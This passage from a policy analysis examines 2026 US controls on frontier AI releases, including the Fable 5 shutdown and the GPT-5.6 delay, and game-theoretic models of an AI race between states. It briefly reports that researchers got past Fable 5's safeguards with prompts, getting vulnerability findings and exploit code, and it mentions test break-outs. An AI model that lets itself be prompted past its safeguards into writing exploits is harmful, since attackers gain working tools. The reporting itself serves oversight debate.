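| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
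| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| Early August | The administration finishes its review framework but does not publish it |

### The June order

Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic at first gave it to only about 50 organisations. The administration then argued for weeks about how to respond. Trump called off a signing ceremony for an executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Early drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with each new model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30 days in the final version as a compromise between the administration's security and anti-regulation factions.

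The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The public may wait longer, because the partners get the model first. The order also says that its framework provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

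### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was released only to trusted cyber defenders. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

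The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. The company found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. But a White House official told Politico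 that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies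 had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to.

### OpenAI's limited launch

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI had already been showing officials the model for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access.

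CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the administration agreed to a public launch on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was planning an open launch on 26 June. That earlier date makes it unusually clear how long the government's request delayed public access, which was 13 days.

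### Why critics call it licensing

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until an authority approves it. Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the United States now has such a system in practice (*The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026; *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Center for American Progress). He says the administration now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can have them. Each step is nominally voluntary or temporary, but after the Fable 5 shutdown, any developer that receives a request knows its model might be shut down if it refuses.

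The claim comes from the right as well as from the administration's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, describes a licensing regime that developers cannot really decline. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had started choosing which organisations would get early access to future models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

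That denial is hard to reconcile with the launch of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for the administration's agreement before releasing it. But ordinary licensing involves published standards and a legal duty to apply for a licence, and this arrangement seems to have neither. Nobody outside the process knows what would happen to a developer that refused.

The public does not know which models the August framework covers, who has a copy, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. According to CBS News, neither side has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. OpenAI did say in September that it had submitted its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive". The Information reported in November that the secrecy had continued into the autumn (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

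Security may not require all of this secrecy. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules for encryption used to state the key lengths they covered, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review without publishing the tests.

### How long is 19 days?

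Anthropic released Mythos 5 about nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.2 five months (153 days) after Fable 5. The 19-day withdrawal was equal to about 30% of the shorter interval and 12% of the longer one. A full 30-day review would equal nearly half of the shorter interval and a fifth of the longer one.

These percentages would measure a slowdown only if work on the next model stopped during the delay. Suppose a company produces a major model every 153 days and the government reviews each one for 30. If the company keeps working on the next model in the meantime, every release comes 30 days late but the interval between releases stays at 153 days. The public is always a month behind, and the delay never grows. If the company instead had to wait for each review to end before continuing, then:

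relative pace = 153 ÷ (153 + 30) ≈ 0.84

Progress would be about 16% slower, and three years' worth of it would take roughly three years and seven months.

The delay caused by a review may also be shorter than the review itself, because a company can test its safeguards while officials test the model, as OpenAI did for several weeks with GPT-5.6. Companies also hold models back for their own reasons. After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic waited about nine weeks before offering the public a model of the same class, more than three times as long as the government's shutdown lasted.

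### Delayed release and delayed training

A release control does not necessarily delay training, because a company can keep using a withheld model to develop the next one. Chips reserved for customers can also go to research while the model is off the market. The company loses user feedback and some revenue, but in June Anthropic was still selling all its other models.

However, the June controls also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who could not use either model for two weeks, until the letter of 26 June restored their access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter.

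For a rough upper limit, suppose that half of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals and that they worked at half speed without the new model:

14 days × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.5 days of research lost

The true loss was probably smaller, because these employees could still use Anthropic's older models and their American colleagues could use the new ones.

The August framework might matter more. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026), citing Axios, says that companies' employees can make only limited use of a new model during its 30-day review. This is a second-hand account of a classified document, and it does not explain how strict the limit is. If the limit covers research, the review will also slow development, and the slowdown will grow as companies rely more on automated AI research. The review would then resemble the proposals for a compulsory waiting period before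 companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Reviews also take staff and computing power. Anthropic promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing, along with dedicated technical teams. Before the launch, it had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers on cyber safeguards by moving people from other work. Some of this effort would have gone into safety anyway, and Anthropic has not published the size of the allocation, so the effect on its research is unknown.

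### No visible dent in the index

The record score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index usually rises 14 points a year, so a 19-day delay equals 0.7 points of progress and a 30-day delay equals 1.2. Either would be hard to see on a chart, because a single new model can raise the record by several points.

The record score rose faster than usual after the summer. The November *Epoch Brief* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That five-point gain equals more than four months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week later. If the government's actions slowed progress at the frontier, other changes more than offset the slowdown.

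The index would probably miss some of the effects because it measures abilities, and a late release delays a model's score without lowering it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 would not delay its score, because the model had already been released.

Timing also makes the comparison harder, because the government intervened when progress was already fast, in response to a sudden improvement in models' hacking ability. Fast progress afterwards therefore does not show that the interventions were harmless. There is also no comparable American frontier developer that the government promised to leave alone. A few months is too short to show whether companies will invest less, or withhold their best models from the public for longer, because they expect officials to interfere. A better test would compare many models over several years, using the dates when each company finished training a model, started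 using it internally and offered it to the public, but companies rarely publish the first two dates.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A separate dispute concerned how the military may use a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI had meanwhile signed its own contract for classified systems, one day after the government acted against Anthropic over the negotiations.

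Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

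The dispute affected who supplies the Pentagon, but there is little sign that it slowed Anthropic's research. The company announced Mythos Preview the month after the designation and released its record-setting Fable 5.2 about six weeks after losing the appeal. The government did not treat the company as a danger in every respect, since the Commerce Department kept its agreement to test Anthropic's models before release.

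The case could still affect development later. If defence contractors drop Claude to protect their own government business, Anthropic will have less money for training. Other developers may decide not to set conditions on military use, which would change what governments do with frontier models but not necessarily how quickly the models improve.

### The task force and the cryptography request

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits the June order, which let the NSA decide which models to cover. The task force's effect on the pace of AI progress will depend on what it recommends and whether the president acts on it, since a task force does not delay models by itself.

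The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research goes further than a release control because it concerns research itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA.

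The companies replied on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Even a complete pause would probably have had little effect on general AI progress, since cryptography is a small part of what these companies study. But it might have slowed the discovery of weaknesses that others could also find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this objection in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

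### Does control cost more time than it saves?

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, warned in June that the new controls threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The delays so far are too short to support much of this warning. GPT-5.6 reached the public less than two weeks late, while estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from about four to eight months.

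Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations with access to Mythos 5 "at any time". Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, told Politico that the approval system was "almost vibes-based" (quoted in PYMNTS). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that if the government recalled every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. Developers have less reason to spend billions of dollars training a model if they cannot predict whether they will be allowed to sell it. So far, though, both companies have kept releasing stronger models.

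The opposite argument is that some control now prevents a much longer stop later. A serious attack with a newly released model could lead Congress to impose far harsher rules. Public distrust of AI is already growing, according to the Center for American Progress, and increasingly takes the form of anger at data centres. Some kind of review also has fairly broad support. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) calls the June order a sound basis for regulation and objects only that it is not mandatory. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

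A simple calculation shows what this argument requires. Suppose a disaster would lead the government to halt frontier development for a year, and that reviews cost 30 days of progress in total. On speed alone, the reviews are worthwhile if they lower the chance of the disaster by more than:

30 ÷ 365 ≈ 8 percentage points

If the reviews cause a delay of only five days, because companies keep working in the meantime, they need to lower the risk by only 1.4 points to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much they lower it.

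The Fable 5 shutdown is a poor example of such a benefit, because attackers could have used other models to find the same flaws, and the shutdown took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to defend their systems. A short review before launch, like the one for GPT-5.6, lets officials look for problems without disrupting a service that customers already depend on.

Release controls also don't prevent accidents that happen before a launch, such as the test break-outs of July and August. To prevent those, officials would need to check how companies contain their models during development. Such checks would bring the government closer to controlling training and could slow frontier AI progress more than anything it did in June.

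## Models and simulations of a race between states

A government that considers slowing its own AI companies has to ask what rival governments will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help answer this. Few of the models include calendar dates, and in most of them a developer gains speed by taking less care. They are therefore better at showing when rivals will accept more danger than at predicting when AGI will arrive.

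### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe several teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

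A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

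s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams or more enmity between them reduces safety. A higher μ, which means a wider range of skill among teams, increases safety because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins.

Information changes the result too. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. Putting μ = 1.5 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

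| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 44% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for them to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them. Adding teams generally increases the danger, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

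A government that merges its country's AI companies lowers n, but it may raise e, since two states could fear each other's success more than companies do. In the middle column, replacing five companies with two hostile state projects lowers the risk from 58% to 50%, while replacing three companies raises it from 44% to 50%. These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI, but they show that a national project could make a race safer or more dangerous depending on how many competitors it replaces.

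### When a small lead decides the race

The highest score always wins in that model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m is called decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

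Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting safety slightly then greatly increases a state's chance of winning. Two states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, which assumes strong enmity, the threshold is a decisiveness of m = 6.

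Models of races between states suggest that a state will see a race as decisive when it expects rapid progress and is confident of the technical route. Frontier AI probably meets these conditions better than it did ten years ago, since adding compute has kept producing better models. If so, published test scores that show two countries nearly level could encourage both to hurry.

A large gap between states can reduce risk or increase it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work on the same problem found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, because a desperate laggard has less to lose.

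*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race over time between two companies, though the same mathematics could describe two states. Each company continuously chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed rate between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of safety research, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. If safety research moved at 0.9 and both companies raced at 1, the gap would grow by 0.1 a year. Racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by slowing down alone, however close safety research comes to full speed, so more money for safety would not be enough to end this race.

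### A two-state example

A simpler game shows why people who accept the same facts can disagree about restraint. As an illustration, suppose that two states each choose once whether to restrain their AI development or race. One state's payoffs are:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other state restrains. Restraint is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when:

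3p > 1 + p, or p > ½

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Both states want mutual restraint, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than restraint. Each state races whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain of the other's restraint still gains by racing. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, would help.

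Which game a government thinks it is playing depends largely on its beliefs about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate every other country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts by such beliefs. Some expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain overwhelming power, which makes racing unilaterally look very attractive. Others expect humanity to lose control of it, which makes racing look terrible even for the winner. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power, in which case there is no single point at which a country wins the race.

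*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states value relative capability over absolute safety, which leads to a prisoner's dilemma in which alignment falls to the lowest level that still works. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon account for the returns that states earn along the way and for their beliefs about costs and timelines. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a sequence of games and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

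### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate where one game turns into another. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses for safety has none but is slower. The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. W is the winner's advantage: if it is 1, a safe loser gets nothing. The last variable, σ, is uncertainty about the technology, and racing helps less when σ is high. If two states are evenly matched and one is pausing, the other should pause too when:

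C ≥ ½ × (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ σ)) − 1

A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. Together they produce three ranges:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Depends on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
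| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

Even in the top row, a government would pause on its own if it thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good, but it would race if it thought the harm and the benefit were about equal.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Polls and letters are also weak evidence of how governments weigh the risk. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

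*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, raising the shared risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect a loss from doing so. The conclusions probably differ because in this model almost all the prize goes to the winner, and a player that waits still suffers if its rival's AI goes wrong. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win safely. The effect of danger on the race therefore depends heavily on whether one state's restraint makes the world any safer while the other carries on.

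### Is a race self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race a bad idea.

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building it. An AI powerful enough to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to lose control of, and a state could probably get that far ahead only through very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop controls. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem for the United States, because China can keep pace if its spies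 get into the project and has more reason to attack if they can't.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race between states is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by showing restraint if the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine.

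The argument is weakest in its assumptions about the size of these payoffs. In another of their examples, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, an outcome they consider just as bad. A state that cares only about survival would go ahead. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, so the argument holds only if states can make their restraint believable and care about little besides survival. A government that greatly values wealth and influence might accept some risk of disaster to win, even if it were sure that its rival would hold back.

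Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, build their case by changing the payoffs one at a time:

| Step in the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

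The numbers are meant to show only the order of the outcomes, but the table makes clear that the case for restraint depends heavily on the last row. The second row is the prisoner's dilemma from the two-state example, so greater danger alone does not stop the race. In the third row, racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the other state does. Restraint becomes clearly better only in the last row, once the chance that the other state holds back exceeds one third. Someone who doubts that rivals would gain much from working together could accept the rest of the argument and still want to race.

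Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give a direct reason why speed raises risk. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that alignment research depends on having advanced models to study, and that such models can do some of the research. That reply is reasonable for technical work but less convincing for treaties, laws and public debate, which still take time even with AI's help.

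### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposes an alternative to racing that requires less trust between states. The proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would disable the rival's project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. No major power would start such a project if all of them expected this response.

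Attacks on a rival's AI infrastructure, if they worked, would be a way for governments to slow the frontier without any agreement to do so. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, give Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example of such attacks. They map how states could build up their own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff while degrading a rival's. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects, not yet a numerical simulation, so it does not show whether such a contest would speed up AI overall or slow it down.

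Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. Wildeford and Delaney put their view in a title, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Abecassis, along with Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, has also written about its limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several problems of their own:

- Bombing data centres does not stop better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, work that now needs the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in Colossus 2 would need about 56,000 in three years, and a country could hide those far more easily.
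- Governments would harden their projects against spies and hackers. That could leave missiles as the only credible threat.
- A state might attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous model in a particular building.
- Everyone has to understand the threat in advance, and there may be one government that does not.

They still do not reject deterrence, because a race also raises the risk of war and they cannot tell whether deterrence or a race raises it more. The strongest argument for MAIM is that it might give governments a few more years, which would help only if they used the time.

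*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should become more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever way AGI arrives. In the two-state example, this would raise the payoff for restraining alone above 0. If that payoff rose above 1, even a state that expected its rival to race would do better to hold back.

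### The case for a fast lead

People who want the United States to move quickly on AI often cite safety as a reason. Aschenbrenner wanted the country to have a lead partly to leave time for safety checks, and he thought Washington could offer China a deal once it was obvious that America would win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's internal affairs, and both countries would accept rules against the technology's spread.

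Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to the idea that a state far ahead in the race can be more careful. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level in the model equals its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.8 gives 0.8.

But the lead in that formula is a lead in capability, which the teams have before they decide how careful to be. More chips or better researchers would count towards it, while speed gained by skipping safety tests would not, because it sacrifices the safety that the lead was supposed to make possible. The model therefore supports export controls or better security against theft more than it supports deregulation.

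A lead may also fail to stop the rival from racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides took equal care. If C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake, so the leader might face the reckless competitor it wanted to avoid.

It is also unclear how large a lead would have to be to prove decisive. Aschenbrenner thought a few months could be enough during an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an advantage over today's AI is not the same as an advantage over a rival one step behind, and that the rival could steal the model or sabotage the project. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to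 overcome. If he is right, a state would gain much less from racing alone than supporters of that strategy believe.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could also make relations between rivals more stable by bringing clarity. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that clarity about who is ahead reduces danger when small leads don't decide the race, but increases it when they do.

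### Does talk of a race start one?

In the first version of the two-state example, expectations alone can cause a race. If each state thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. If speeches about an AI race lower that estimate to 40%, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. Both states then race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would make no difference, because both states would race anyway.

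The Cold War missile race offers some support for the idea. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. It went on to build over 1,000 by 1965. But this was a race to produce more of an existing weapon, and American leaders had other reasons to build missiles.

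Fear of a rival also drove the atomic bomb project. Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, but later wrote that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Japan's Fifth Generation project prompted American and British programmes several times its size. In both cases, governments responded to a rival that was doing less than they thought.

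The mechanism may already be affecting arguments about AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025, for example, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Congress did not pass the ban. AI companies have an obvious interest in this argument, since they can use it to claim that any rule they dislike would help China.

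Whether China is racing depends on how racing is defined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as acting mainly to reach AGI before others. In 2025 they thought no such race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. They cited research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and resources supported the view that it was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

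Chinese policy since then fits this reading better than it fits a race to AGI. Beijing has not merged its AI companies or pooled their chips, and it has told state-funded data centres not to use American chips, which are the best available. These choices look more like those of a government that wants self-sufficiency than one that wants to reach AGI first above all else.

There is evidence on the other side. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, backed by over $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, not the government's, but the Chinese government could quickly adopt the same goal, and a secret state project might leave little public evidence. The American record is also mixed, since an official commission recommended a race to AGI but the administration took the leading American model off the market for 19 days.

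There is decent evidence that China was not in an all-out race by late 2026, and no direct evidence that American talk of one has changed Chinese policy. To find out whether it has, researchers would need to know what Chinese officials believed about American intentions before and after particular speeches or policies, and whether spending changed afterwards.

### Simulation games and war games

Role-playing games let people try out decisions that governments have not yet had to make. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reviews 43 of these games, drawing on the experience of the people who ran them. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. According to Katzke and Futerman, teams that were behind in the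 race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

This is a useful warning about what a laggard might do, and it agrees with the formal models in which a hostile laggard takes more risks. But "regularly" doesn't give a percentage, and a review based on facilitators' experience is a poor source for how often governments took over companies or sped up development. The review therefore cannot confirm or correct the AIR-10 workshop's 34% estimate for a US-led project.

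RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises concentrate on a single crisis. In one scenario, players act as senior American national security officials after a major cyberattack involving AI, without knowing who or what is responsible. Such an exercise can reveal missing plans and confusion about who is in charge, but it is less informative about the pace of AI progress because the dangerous AI already exists when the scenario begins.

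Players' choices in a game are weak evidence of what real governments would do, partly because players don't risk losing an election, a fortune or a city. A game that lasts a few hours also leaves out the months a real government would spend arguing with Congress, courts and companies, which probably makes dramatic action too easy. Volunteers tend to be interested in AI risk already. The designers also decide in advance how powerful AI can become and whether the leader gains a decisive advantage, and rules that reward the first team to reach superintelligence will naturally produce races.

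Replacing the people with AI models does not solve this problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Those models are now far out of date, and their choices were never good evidence of what a president would do.

Games would be more informative if organisers ran the same scenario many times and changed one fact at random, such as whether intelligence reports put the rival three months behind or twelve. They could count how often players merged companies, sped up training or proposed a pause in each version. The counts themselves would still be unreliable, but a large difference between versions would show which beliefs push people towards a race, which formal models already make predictions about.

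## Coordination between states, and the risks of state-run AI

In most formal models of a race, rivals hold back only when they trust each other or when an agreement makes racing less attractive. AI companies would struggle to arrange this among themselves, because a pact to slow down might break competition law and American companies cannot make Chinese ones join. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that some useful kinds of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

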